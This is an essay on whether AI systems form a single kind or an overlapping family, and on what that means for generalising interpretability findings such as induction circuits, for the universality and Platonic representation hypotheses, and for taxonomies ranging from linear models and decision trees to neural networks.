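# Do AI systems form one kind of model or a heterogeneous family? Consequences for classifying representations and interpretability methods

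## What is being asked: models, kinds and taxonomies

Interpretability research studies how a trained AI system gets from its inputs to its outputs. Researchers usually work on neural networks, which are large networks of simple numerical units whose connection strengths, called weights, are fitted to data. They study one network at a time, look for parts with a recognisable function, and name those parts. They also sort their techniques into types. Both practices are useful only if AI systems are similar enough for a name coined for one to help in studying another.

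The best-known part of this sort is the induction circuit. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Elhage and colleagues first identified it in 2021 in a two-layer toy language model. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Most such models are transformers, networks whose layers contain attention heads. At each position, a head assigns weights to other positions and copies information from those with the highest weights. Suppose a text contains the name "Michael Jordan" and, some lines later, "Michael" again. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head has already copied into the position of "Jordan" the information that "Michael" came just before it. In the later layer, an induction head at the second "Michael" gives most of its weight to the position carrying that information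 and copies "Jordan" from there, which raises the probability of "Jordan" as the next token. The same two steps can complete a repeated "Marie Curie" or a repeated string of random tokens, because they don't depend on the content.

A researcher who finds this circuit in one language model learns a fair amount about others, because heads that fit the description appear in models of many sizes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, adds that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but keeps the same core principle. The evidence is weaker for larger models, though. Researchers have removed the heads from small attention-only models and found that the models then made worse use of their context, but the evidence for large models is mostly behavioural, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*.

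More surprisingly, induction heads also appear in protein models. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied ESM-3 and ESM-C, two transformers that read strings of amino acids and predict a hidden one. Proteins often contain the same segment twice, and both models use either copy to complete the other, partly with induction heads. Of ESM-3's 1,152 attention heads, 149 mattered consistently for the task. Ninety-nine of those attended to positions a fixed distance away, as some heads in text models do, and a small group were induction heads. Another 43 favoured particular amino acids, which reflects the protein data. The two models also differed from each other, since ESM-3 used neurons sensitive to the local folding of the protein chain and ESM-C did not. Pomerants and colleagues relate this difference to ESM-3's training on structures and functional annotations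 as well as sequences.

Older convolutional image classifiers have no attention heads, so the induction circuit cannot occur in them as described. The looser expectation that networks with similar training develop similar parts might still carry over. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give induction circuits and the curve detectors that researchers have found across vision models as two examples of recurring patterns.

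A decision tree's behaviour also comes from data. The fitting procedure splits the range of one input variable, splits the resulting regions again, and then assigns each final region a simple value, such as a constant. A tree has no layers or attention heads, so findings about induction circuits don't apply to it.

Differences in subject matter are a poor guide to these answers. A protein is no more like English prose than a photograph is, yet the circuit appeared in the protein models. ESM-3 shares with a text model both an architecture and a task in which detecting repeats is useful, and a single case cannot show which of these explains the circuit.

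### The working vocabulary

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations. A representation is an internal state that researchers take to stand for something, though in machine learning the word often just means a layer's activations. A feature is a property that a network encodes, such as "this text is in French", often as a direction in the space of its activations. Researchers define the term differently. Bereska and Gavves define it as a fundamental unit of representation that can't be broken down into simpler independent factors. A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation.

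A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to see whether it can recover some property from them. Success is ambiguous because a capable probe may itself have learned the property. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a long list. Researchers hope that each direction matches one feature. They use sparse autoencoders because single neurons often respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. This is probably because networks represent more features than they have neurons.

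### Two senses of "model"

The word "model" has two meanings in this debate, and they are easily confused. A trained model is an AI system whose behaviour came from fitting parameters to data. Interpretability researchers study models in this sense. A scientific model is anything scientists use to study something else, such as an equation, a simulation or a fruit fly.

One system can be both a scientific model and a trained model. A biologist uses ESM-3 as a scientific model, an instrument for learning about proteins, so a wrong prediction is a fault in the instrument. Pomerants and colleagues treat it as a trained model, an object in its own right, and its wrong predictions are then facts about that object like any others. They examine these predictions, but base their account of the mechanism on the correct ones.

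Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, makes a related distinction between understanding a model and understanding the world with it. Someone understands a model, in his sense, to the extent that they grasp the function it computes, for example by seeing how a change in the input changes the output. He sets aside whether that function is true to anything outside the model. He uses this distinction to answer a common objection to linear models, that they are sensitive to which variables the analyst picks. He accepts the objection but treats it as a problem for understanding the world, since the function the model computes is still just as clear.

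The line between trained models and scientific models blurs when researchers use one trained model to study others, and this matters for interpretability. Researchers took apart the two-layer toy model because they hoped to learn about larger language models. They were using it as a scientific model of those larger models, and whether it resembles them closely enough is an empirical question. Applying claims about scientific models to trained networks is riskier. The philosopher Walter Veit's "model anarchism", the thesis that scientific models are too diverse to support useful general taxonomies, is about the instruments of science, and extending it to trained networks requires further argument.

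### What makes a class a kind

Natural kinds are groupings that reflect the structure of the world rather than the interests of the people doing the grouping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) lists six criteria that such a grouping might have to meet. Interpretability needs the criterion that a kind supports induction, meaning that investigators can expect what they learn from some members to hold for the rest. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds* gives this as the realist's explanation of why categories like "water" and "dog" are so useful to human thinkers. White things share a color, but they fail this criterion because studying snow teaches investigators nothing else about chalk.

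Trained networks are artefacts, and philosophers disagree about whether a kind with only artificial members can count as natural. Interpretability researchers do not need to settle this, because a class of networks that supports induction is useful to them whether or not it is a natural kind.

On the strictest account, every kind has an essence, a property or set of properties that all its members have and nothing else has. Chemical elements fit this account well. An atom with 17 protons is chlorine, an atom with 18 is argon, and no atom lies in between. It is easy to define an essence for AI models, such as "a system whose behaviour came from fitting parameters to data", but this definition covers both a decision tree and ESM-3, and very little follows from it about the internal structure of either.

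Ludwig Wittgenstein rejected the demand for a common property in sections 65 to 71 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), using games as his example. Board games resemble card games in some respects, and card games resemble ball games in others. Many games have winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball at a wall neither wins nor loses. Chess and tennis both take skill, but of different sorts. Wittgenstein called these overlapping similarities family resemblances, and compared the concept to a thread whose strength comes from many overlapping fibres, none of which runs the whole length. He considered the reply that all games share the long disjunction of their properties, and dismissed it as playing with words. He also denied that a concept needs a sharp boundary. People can draw one for a special purpose, but they could already use the concept without it.

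The family-resemblance account allows one word to cover a varied class, so sharing the word gives little support for induction. Suppose the first system in a series has properties A, B, C and D, the second has B, C, D and E, and each later system shifts by one property in the same way. Neighbours share three properties, but the first and fifth systems share none, and a finding that depends on D can extend to the fourth system but not the fifth. Scholars also disagree about what makes the members a family. In *Wittgenstein and Family Concepts*, Al Zoubi (2016) examines three readings of Wittgenstein's passage. The first relies on similarities alone, the second on how a concept grew historically from case to case, and the third combines the two, treating similarity as one relation among several. On the historical reading, a shared name may mean only that one technique developed from another,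 which is a weak reason to expect a circuit found in one to occur in the other.

Richard Boyd's property clusters are a middle position. As with family resemblance, no member needs to have every property in the cluster, but the properties occur together for a reason, and that reason justifies induction. Boyd's model case is the biological species. Where colouring is camouflage, most members of a species share it because predators kill those that don't. For neural networks, the obvious candidate for such a cause is training. If the same objective, architecture and data push every training run towards the same useful parts, finding one of those parts in one network is a reason to look for it in another.

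A known weakness of Boyd's account, raised by Carl Craver, is that people decide partly by convention when two mechanisms are of the same kind and where one mechanism ends and the next begins. Matthew Slater responded by dropping the mechanism and requiring only that the cluster be stable enough to support inference. Interpretability faces the difficulty Craver raised. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it means for two networks to have the "same" circuit, given that heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily. He proposes several measures, and two circuits can match on some but not others. The measures are whether the parts do the same job, sit at a similar depth, appear at the same point in training, connect to similar neighbours, or occupy the same region of weight space.

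John Dupré goes further and holds that there are countless legitimate ways of sorting the world. All of them are real, they cut across one another, and which one to use depends on what the investigator wants to know. On this view, ESM-3 might belong with text models in a study of attention heads and with older repeat-finding programs in a study of proteins.

A finding can also generalize across things that need not form a kind. Positively charged objects repel one another whether they are atomic nuclei or balloons, and physicists can know this without treating charged things as a kind. Induction heads may be similar. Perhaps they arise in any network that has attention heads and whose data contain useful repeats. The finding would then apply to exactly the networks that meet those two conditions, whether or not "AI models" names a kind.

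### Dividing the question

Trott treats the problem as one of samples and populations. He defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. Evidence from one instance supports a wider claim only relative to a reference class, the population of models the researcher wants the claim to cover. Nobody yet knows what a representative sample of language models would look like, and most work in the field does not attempt such sampling. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes the bulk of this work as ad hoc interpretation tailored to one fixed task and model.

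The reference class might be all AI systems, including decision trees, or only neural networks, or only transformer language models. At its narrowest, it might be networks of one architecture that differ only in the random starting point of their training. The members might be alike in forming the same representations or using the same mechanisms, or merely in being systems for which the notion of a representation makes sense or to which the same methods apply. Systems can be alike in one of these ways but not another. For example, two networks could encode the same feature but compute it by different circuits. Researchers presenting evidence for universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn the same features and circuits, therefore need to specify whether their evidence concerns features or circuits.

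When the question covers all AI systems, the answer already differs between methods and mechanisms. A researcher can vary the inputs of a decision tree, a linear model or a transformer and record how the outputs change, because this test needs no access to the model's internals. Probing, however, requires activations, which a decision tree does not have. Even where a common goal makes sense, the way of reaching it varies. Räz found that people understand a linear model through the form of its equation, in which the same change in an input has the same effect everywhere, and a decision tree through a sequence of yes-or-no splits. He calls this heterogeneity benign and compares it with mathematical proof, where different theorems need different methods but anyone competent can check whether a given proof works. His cases are all simple regression models, and he focuses more on the functions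 they compute than on their inner workings, so the comparison is encouraging for neural networks but does not show that anything similar is available for them.

Even at the narrow end, Trott's own experiment found only partial agreement between models. He took Pythia, a family of open language models, in four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds of each, and tracked the heads that attend to the previous token. These heads emerged at very similar times, after roughly a thousand training steps (about two billion tokens), and a single curve fitted to all the runs accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the strength of the strongest head. Their position in the network varied considerably more. Trott measured where the heads direct their attention, which he calls necessary but not sufficient for establishing what they do.

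The problem remains even when the class is narrowed to a single network. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task also explains the same model's behaviour on another version. One task was to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something, and its versions differed in syntax or in the number of people mentioned. Of 136 pairs of versions, 86 transferred in one direction only, so fewer than half transferred both ways. The overlap between two circuits' connections was a poor predictor of whether they transferred. On a scale where 1 means identical, the median overlap in their most important connections was 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both.

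## The view that AI models are one kind

The case for treating AI models as one kind starts from how they are trained. Its defenders accept that networks differ in architecture, training data and random starting weights, but they expect these differences to matter less as networks improve, because good solutions to a hard problem tend to resemble one another.

### The universality hypothesis

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) made an early attempt to test this in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four image classifiers with the same data and architecture, changing only the random seed. The networks' accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of one another, but they could have reached them in different ways. To find out, the researchers matched each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activations correlated with it best. In the first layer, the best pairs correlated at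 nearly 1 and the worst at about 0.3. They concluded that the networks shared a core of features, but that each also had rare features with no counterpart in the others. Sometimes groups of units matched even though the individual units didn't. For example, one network might use six units to represent the variety of human faces while another used five.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) built a research programme on the hypothesis that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Researchers widely accept that the first layer of a vision model learns to detect edges at particular angles. If later layers also contain meaningful features, the paper argues, it would hardly be surprising for those features to recur too, and to connect in the same ways. The team had found curve detectors in four architectures. They had also found high-low frequency detectors, which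 respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other, and so help locate the edge of an object against a blurred background. In an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah called the recurrence of circuits the most remarkable part, because it means that networks learn the same weights between the same neurons.

This evidence concerned a couple of low-level visual features, and Olah and colleagues called it anecdotal. They said better evidence would require carefully characterising several features, showing that those same features form in many models, and then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them. Correlations between units are not enough, since a fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies would correlate strongly despite being different features. They would count it as extremely strong evidence if someone used an artificial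 network to predict an unknown feature of biological brains and neuroscientists then found it.

Bereska and Gavves distinguish two forms of the hypothesis. Under strong universality, the same core features and circuits arise in all networks trained on similar tasks and data with similar techniques. Under weak universality, networks reach analogous solutions by common principles, but the features and circuits that implement them vary with the seed, architecture and training settings. The two protein models, which do the same task with partly different neurons, fit the weak form well. Bereska and Gavves report that tests of shared circuits have so far supported the weak form and not the strong one.

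Even the strong form covers only networks with similar tasks, data and techniques, so it doesn't imply that an image classifier and a language model share any circuits. The original formulation in *Zoom In* was broader, applying "across models and tasks".

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) dropped most of those conditions. It argues that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, with images and captions as shadows cast by the same world. The hypothesis combines two claims, that all strong networks represent data in the same way and that this shared representation reflects the world that produced the data. The first could be true without the second,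 for instance if every network picked up the same distortion from the same internet text.

Their claim is about similarities between inputs. A representation, in their definition, is a function *f* that assigns a vector to each input, and its kernel records how alike the network treats any two inputs:

K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩

The right-hand side is the inner product of the two vectors. Two networks are aligned to the extent that their kernels agree, for example if both place a beagle closer to a wolf than to a teapot. To compare a vision model with a language model, the researchers give one the images and the other the captions. Rotating all of a network's vectors together leaves every inner product unchanged, so two networks could have identical kernels even if none of their neurons matched. Any direction that encodes a feature in one network would then have a counterpart in the other,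 but the circuits that compute the feature could still differ. Even complete Platonic convergence would therefore guarantee the shared features that Olah and colleagues hoped for, but not the shared circuits.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence, and each depends on a premise that could be false.

The multitask scaling premise is that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so each additional task or piece of data narrows the options. This must be true in a weak sense, because a representation that handles ten tasks also handles any five of them. But convergence also requires the remaining representations to resemble one another. The premise would fail in this stronger sense if new tasks ruled out almost nothing, or if the few remaining representations were very different. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) gives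 some reason to doubt the stronger sense. It analyses a type of deep linear network, simple enough to solve exactly, that can converge perfectly, yet most of its solutions with the lowest possible error don't converge. In that setting, solving the task perfectly isn't enough for convergence, and something about training has to favour the shared solutions.

Greater capacity may make networks' representations more similar. If a best representation exists, two large networks can both reach it, while two small ones may be unable to express it and miss it in different ways. This argument fails if several representations are equally good, if different objectives favour different ones, or if training doesn't find the best. It depends heavily on there being a single optimum, which Huh and colleagues assume. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that networks and their capacity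 are unlikely to explain alignment fully, because the vectors being compared also depend on the inputs researchers choose.

*Simplicity bias.* A large network can fit the same data in an enormous number of ways, so capacity alone might produce more variety. Proponents of convergence reply that deep networks favour simple fits, and that larger networks do so more strongly. This reply fails if the bias does not grow with size. Another serious worry is that simplicity may depend on the architecture, so that the simplest solution for a convolutional network is not the simplest for a transformer. The bias would then do little to support convergence across architectures.

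Huh and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of where convergence might end. They imagine a world of discrete events in which every observation, whether a picture or a caption, corresponds to exactly one event. A learner sees pairs of observations and has to tell those that occurred close together from those drawn at random. With enough data, and under mild conditions, the best such learner has a kernel that equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information of each pair:

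PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

This measures how much more often *a* and *b* occur together than they would by chance. Since pictures and captions both correspond one-to-one with events, they have the same probabilities, so a learner that sees only pictures ends up with the same kernel as one that sees only captions. As a check on real data, the researchers derived one layout of colours from how often they occur together in images and another from language models. Both roughly matched the layout of human colour perception.

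Real observations do not correspond one-to-one with events. No caption conveys everything a person sees in a total solar eclipse, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a weaker version of their hypothesis, in which the information that two kinds of data share limits how closely their representations can align. They also note that the alignment they measured between vision and language models reached only 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) has since challenged these measurements on technical grounds.

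There is also a philosophical objection. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), measures of similarity can't settle what a representation is about. Even if two networks group the same inputs together, it remains open whether the relevant state represents only dogs or also the occasional fox. The paper suggests a more modest reading, on which networks converge on a statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. Interpretability researchers could accept this reading, because findings would carry over between networks whether or not the shared model counted as a representation of reality.

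Huh and colleagues concede that AI developers often aim for human-like systems and prefer designs that suit the available hardware. This concession matters more for whether AI models form a kind, since networks might be alike because people build them in similar ways. Findings would then still transfer between today's networks, but there would be little reason to expect them to hold if people changed how they build AI.

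### Explanatory optimism

Even if all networks had the same parts, people might be unable to understand any of them. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the steps by which a network computes its outputs. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare the concepts a machine uses with those a human understands. Some machine concepts may be merely unfamiliar, and people could learn them with effort and a good explanation. Others, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, might be impossible to translate into human terms.

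Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise, that is, when they use regularities in old data to handle new data. The strong form covers everything important for the system's behaviour, and the weak form covers most of it. Both forms apply only to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. The strong form also assumes that humans have enough time, memory devices and other cognitive tools. The principle is a claim that the explanations exist, so a research team might still fail to find them.

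They think that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without at least the weak form, because they take its goal to be explanations that match the network's own intermediate steps as well as its outputs. If those steps depend on alien concepts, no explanation can be both accurate and intelligible. But "intractable" is too strong if it covers every use of the field's methods. If humans could understand only a tenth of what matters in a network, but that tenth included the mechanism by which it refuses dangerous requests, most researchers would be very glad to have it.

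Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no argument that the principle is true. They connect it with the physicist David Deutsch's idea of explanatory universality, on which some intelligences could explain any other of the same class, much as one general-purpose computer can simulate another. Explanatory universality is separate from the universality of features and circuits, since every network might contain the same alien circuit, or each might contain a different one that people can readily understand. They also deny that a single procedure could find the best explanations for all models and purposes, because what counts as best depends on the interpreter's concepts and aims. The principle would therefore make networks that generalise alike only in being explicable.

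### The argument from need

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) call universality a fundamental premise of the field. Without it, they write, efforts to understand large language models would be "practically doomed to failure", because each network could have its own procedure for the same task and identifying circuits would be a combinatorially unsolvable problem.

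If interpretability needs universality to succeed, anyone who wants it to succeed has a reason to hope for universality, but no evidence of it. The need would count as evidence only if we also knew that interpretability succeeds on the scale required, which is in doubt. Working out a circuit inside one network shows only that this network was tractable. Finding the same circuit in a second network is evidence for universality, but it is direct evidence that doesn't depend on the argument from need. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists universality among the field's core hypotheses and transfer beyond transformers among its open problems, which seems the right status for both.

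The field would probably survive, too. Olah and colleagues thought that the failure of universality "wouldn't be completely fatal" to research on circuits. Researchers would have to concentrate on the handful of models that matter most to society and hope that developers stopped replacing them every year. That prospect is unattractive, and developers have not stopped. But the amount of work would grow with the number of networks worth studying, which is much smaller than the number that exist because so many products are built on a few general-purpose models. Methods might also carry over between models even if findings don't. For example, a technique for locating circuits could work on every transformer even if it located a different circuit in each one.

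The best defense of universality is that a working assumption doesn't need to be known to be true. Olah and colleagues partly defend their claims this way, as proposals about how it is useful to understand networks. Their precedent is the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two survive in modern cell theory. The third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong, but stating it boldly did no lasting harm. Researchers who assume that every network is unique have no particular reason to look for curve detectors in the next vision model. Those who assume universality do, and they learn something whether or not the detectors are there.

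This is a good defence, but it has conditions. The assumption must be falsifiable, so researchers must decide in advance what would count as the "same" circuit, which Trott showed to be difficult. They must also look for parts they don't expect, because searching only for known circuits would miss the unmatched units that Li and colleagues found, and would lead the field to believe in universality whether or not it was true. The defence justifies testing a taxonomy on new networks, but not claiming that the taxonomy covers them.

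### Which taxonomies the view would license

If strong universality were true, researchers could compile a single catalogue of parts for each broad class of networks. Olah and colleagues imagined one for vision, a "periodic table of visual features". An entry such as "curve detector" would describe what the feature is expected to respond to, which earlier features should feed into it and which later ones should use it. The catalogue would cover networks trained on similar images for similar tasks by similar methods. Language models would need their own catalogue, which might or might not overlap with the visual one.

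Weak universality would support a taxonomy of solutions, though the parts that implement each solution could vary between networks. One category might be "completes a pattern by finding an earlier copy", and researchers would have to work out separately how each network does this. The recurring patterns that interpretability researchers call motifs might serve as categories, but the term has two senses. Bereska and Gavves use it for patterns that recur across models, whereas the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability articles, uses it for patterns that repeat within one network. Finding a motif in the second sense is not evidence that other networks contain it.

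The Platonic hypothesis would justify a common map of which inputs networks treat as similar, and with it a shared list of features across vision and language, but not a list of circuits. Huh and colleagues also restrict their argument to systems optimised to do well at many tasks. They say that a program that predicts protein structure and a car that follows lanes might have little in common. Their argument therefore gives no particular reason to expect a protein model to resemble a text model, even though both can contain induction heads.

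None of these hypotheses covers all AI models, since none applies to decision trees. The most detailed taxonomy, the catalogue of parts, requires the most similarity in how models are trained.

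## The view that AI models are a family of overlapping classes

A middle view is that no single taxonomy fits all AI models, but narrower taxonomies can fit some classes of them. On this view, a decision tree and a language model may have nothing useful in common, but some classes are uniform enough that a finding about one member holds for the rest. A model may belong to several of these classes.

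### Weisberg's three classes of scientific model

The view has a precedent in how philosophers of science classify scientific models. Scientists use many types of model, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no uniform terminology for them. Michael Weisberg's book *Simulation and Similarity* (2013) proposes three classes: concrete, mathematical and computational. Concrete models are physical objects. In the 1950s, according to Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania publication, the US Army Corps of Engineers built a one-acre model of San Francisco Bay to find out whether damming the bay would solve the area's water problems. Weisberg's example of a mathematical model is the Lotka–Volterra model, which relates the numbers of predators and prey. His example of a computational model is Thomas Schelling's model of urban segregation, in which simulated residents move house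 when too few of their neighbours are like them.

Weisberg thinks that a philosophical account of modelling needs exactly these categories. Winsberg (2013), reviewing *Simulation and Similarity*, is sceptical. A laboratory fruit fly and an orrery, a mechanical model of the planets, both count as concrete models, but scientists trust them for different reasons. They apply findings about the fly to other organisms because the fly shares an evolutionary history, or a DNA-based genetic system, with them. They trust the orrery because they think its maker built it to match the real orbits, so it can be wrong in a way that a fly cannot. Winsberg also complains that the scheme ignores theory. A model of the hydrogen atom derived from quantum mechanics has a different standing from one built to fit the observations.

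Weisberg's classes are not much help with trained networks. Every network that a scientist uses as a model would presumably count as computational, so the scheme would not separate an image classifier from a language model. Winsberg's objection is more useful here, because a class supports induction only if there is a common reason to trust inferences from its members. The two-layer toy transformer is more like the fly than the orrery. Researchers draw conclusions from it because larger models have a similar architecture and learn in a similar way, not because someone built an induction head into it to depict them.

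Veit (2020), in *Model Pluralism*, thinks that even Weisberg's scheme does not go far enough and that philosophers still generalise too readily about models. He quotes O'Connor and Weatherall's remark that analysis should focus on sets of models that "hang together in ways relevant for the analysis at hand", a position close to the middle view.

### A taxonomy of AI by analogy

Greif (2019), in *Exploring Minds*, classifies AI systems directly, but as models of thinking rather than as objects to take apart. He starts from Mary Hesse's distinction between material and formal analogies. In a material analogy, the model visibly resembles its target, as a scale aeroplane in a wind tunnel resembles the full-sized one. In a formal analogy, the same equations apply to things that don't look alike. For example, Mathieu's equation describes both an elliptical membrane and a balancing acrobat.

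Hesse assumed that material analogies come before any theory of the target and that formal analogies depend on one. Greif treats whether an analogy is material or formal as a separate question from whether it comes before a theory or depends on one. This gives four combinations, and he finds an approach to AI for each.

| | Draws on an existing theory | Needs no existing theory |
|---|---|---|
| Material analogy | Imitating human behaviour, as in Alan Turing's imitation game | Modelling cognitive processes, as in David Marr's account of the stages of vision |
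| Formal analogy | Treating thought as computation, as in Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis | Modelling general intelligence, as in logic-based AI and deep learning for image recognition |

Deep learning appears in two of these cells. An engineer's image classifier belongs with general intelligence, because its stages of processing need not correspond to anything in the nervous system. But some researchers use deep networks to study how people form abstractions from what they see, and that work belongs with the modelling of cognitive processes. Greif accepts such overlaps, saying that the approaches sometimes blend into each other and differ only in their main focus. He sorts models by how and why researchers build them, so one network could occupy both cells.

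This makes his taxonomy a poor guide to what is inside a system. A hand-written theorem prover and an image network fall in the same cell, though the prover has no learned weights. Interpretability researchers may get more use from another of Hesse's ideas that Greif discusses, the neutral analogy. This is a likeness that scientists suppose without yet knowing whether it holds. Physicists once supposed that light travels through an "ether" as sound travels through air, and the predictions they drew from this failed. If researchers find an induction head in a toy transformer and suppose that a larger model has one too, that likeness is a neutral analogy until someone looks for the head in the larger model.

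Sorting by function has a similar problem. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) tries to establish real kinds of AI system and concludes that its attempt fails. The function "predictor" puts medical risk scores, matchmaking algorithms, facial recognition and military targeting software into one kind. More detailed descriptions of the function pick out successively narrower kinds within it, and an investigator can stop at any level. The paper is about whole AI systems, of which a trained model is only a part, but the difficulty is the same for trained models. A decision tree and a neural network might both predict the same medical risk.

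### Four models that people can understand

Räz's work on interpretability is a better example of limited classes, because he sorts models by the mathematical form of the functions they compute. His four cases are all regression models, which predict one number from others.

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ

Suppose such a model predicts the monthly rent of a flat as 300 + 12 × area − 20 × distance, with the area in square metres and the distance from the city centre in kilometres. For a flat of 50 square metres, 5 kilometres from the centre, it predicts 300 + 600 − 100 = 800. Räz lists several properties that make this function easy to grasp. Each weight has a plain meaning, and the contributions add up without affecting one another. With one or two inputs, a person can draw the function as a line or a plane. An extra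 square metre adds 12 to the predicted rent of every flat, so someone who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves everywhere.

A small decision tree for the same task might work like this:

- If the area is over 60 square metres, predict 1,200.
- If the area is 60 or less and the distance is 4 kilometres or less, predict 900.
- If the area is 60 or less and the distance is over 4 kilometres, predict 750.

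The general formula is

f(x) = Σ cᵢ · I(x ∈ Rᵢ)

where each Rᵢ is a region of possible inputs, cᵢ is the prediction for that region, and I equals 1 if the flat falls in the region and 0 if it doesn't. The 50-square-metre flat now gets 750. An extra square metre makes no difference to it, but going from 60 to 61 square metres at the same distance adds 450. Distance matters for small flats and not for large ones. Trying out changes near one flat would therefore be a bad way to learn this function. A person has to start with the whole set of splits and then look up the value in each region.

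Räz calls linear models and decision trees two paradigms of interpretability, and he found no mathematical property of their functions that explains why both are interpretable. Linear functions are smooth, while a tree's function has jumps. The only functions in both families are constants, which predict the same number for every input. The two kinds of model also become hard to interpret for different reasons. A tree that keeps splitting can fit any finite data set perfectly, so only small trees are interpretable. Linear models are less prone to this kind of overfitting, but people can no longer grasp one as a whole when it has too many inputs.

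His other two cases are more flexible. A generalised additive model, or GAM, replaces each weight with a curve:

f(X) = α + f₁(X₁) + … + fₙ(Xₙ)

The fitting procedure adjusts one curve at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats this until the curves barely change. The curve for area could show rent rising steeply up to 50 square metres and more slowly after that. People can understand the model by plotting each curve separately, because the effect of area is the same at every distance. For the same reason, a GAM can't express the tree's rule that distance matters only for small flats.

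Multivariate adaptive regression splines, or MARS, can express such interactions. The method builds its function from pieces that are zero on one side of a threshold and rise in a straight line on the other. The piece (area − 40)₊, for example, is zero up to 40 square metres and grows by one with each square metre after that. MARS can also multiply pieces together. A model of rent might be

600 + 10 × (area − 40)₊ + 2 × (area − 40)₊ × (6 − distance)₊

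According to this model, being 2 kilometres from the centre instead of 5 adds 60 to the rent of a 50-square-metre flat and 240 to that of an 80-square-metre flat. To make a larger model readable, an analyst can group its terms by the number of variables in each, then plot those that involve one or two. In the rent model, area has one effect by itself and another in combination with distance, but distance has no effect by itself.

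MARS comes closest to uniting the two paradigms, since it splits the inputs as a tree does and adds weighted terms as a linear model does. Räz argues that the two remain distinct inside it. After adding terms, the method prunes them with a score that balances accuracy against simplicity. Both extra variables and extra splits count against simplicity, and no theory determines how much weight each should get, so the analyst has to choose between a more linear model and a more tree-like one.

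Räz draws four dimensions of interpretability from these cases. A model is generally harder to understand if it has more inputs, if it is larger, if the curves for single inputs are more complicated, or if inputs interact in more numerous and complex ways. He doubts that anyone can combine these into one score. Counting how many variables interact at once is not enough to rank models, because a small tree can involve several interacting variables and still be easy to follow when each interaction is just a series of yes-or-no questions. GAMs and MARS are also hard to rank against each other, since GAMs allow complicated curves but no interactions, while MARS allows some interactions between simple pieces. Deep neural networks are hard to interpret on all four dimensions.

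So interpretability differs between classes of model, but Räz can state clearly what it consists in for each class, as the middle view predicts. His classes are unusually favourable cases, though. All linear models are alike in the relevant ways because mathematicians define them that way, as Räz points out. "Language model" and "image network" name an architecture, a task or a type of data, and none of these guarantees that the members work alike inside.

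### Classes among neural networks

Some researchers have derived the classes from data. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) compares vision models using several measures of representational similarity. Single measures gave incomplete or unstable groupings. Combining the measures grouped the models by architecture and training method. All the self-supervised models, which learn from images without human labels, fell into one cluster, whether they were convolutional networks or transformers.

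*Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) sorts models by how well their layers match activity in 180 regions of the human brain. Language models were mostly separate from vision models, even when both were transformers. Modern convolutional networks with shortcut connections between layers formed a tight group, and older ones without these connections formed a smaller group. Transformers were spread widely.

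These results favour the middle view over a single kind and suggest that "transformer" is too broad a class for some purposes. They are weaker evidence that the groups are real, because a method that sorts models into a branching tree will produce branches whatever the models are like, and the first study found that the groups depend on the measure used. That study calls the clusters "species" of vision models, but the word implies a common cause as well as a resemblance.

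### Five systems compared

To help show how much we can infer from a resemblance, the table compares the linear model and the decision tree above with three neural networks: a convolutional image classifier trained on labelled photographs, a transformer language model trained only to predict the next token, and a convolutional game-playing agent trained on the results of games against itself. All five are trained models by definition, so the table leaves that property out.

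| Property | Linear model | Decision tree | Image network | Language model | Game-playing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from examples labelled by people | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Computes weighted sums | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The effect of one input depends on others | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Short enough for a person to read in full | yes | yes | no | no | no |
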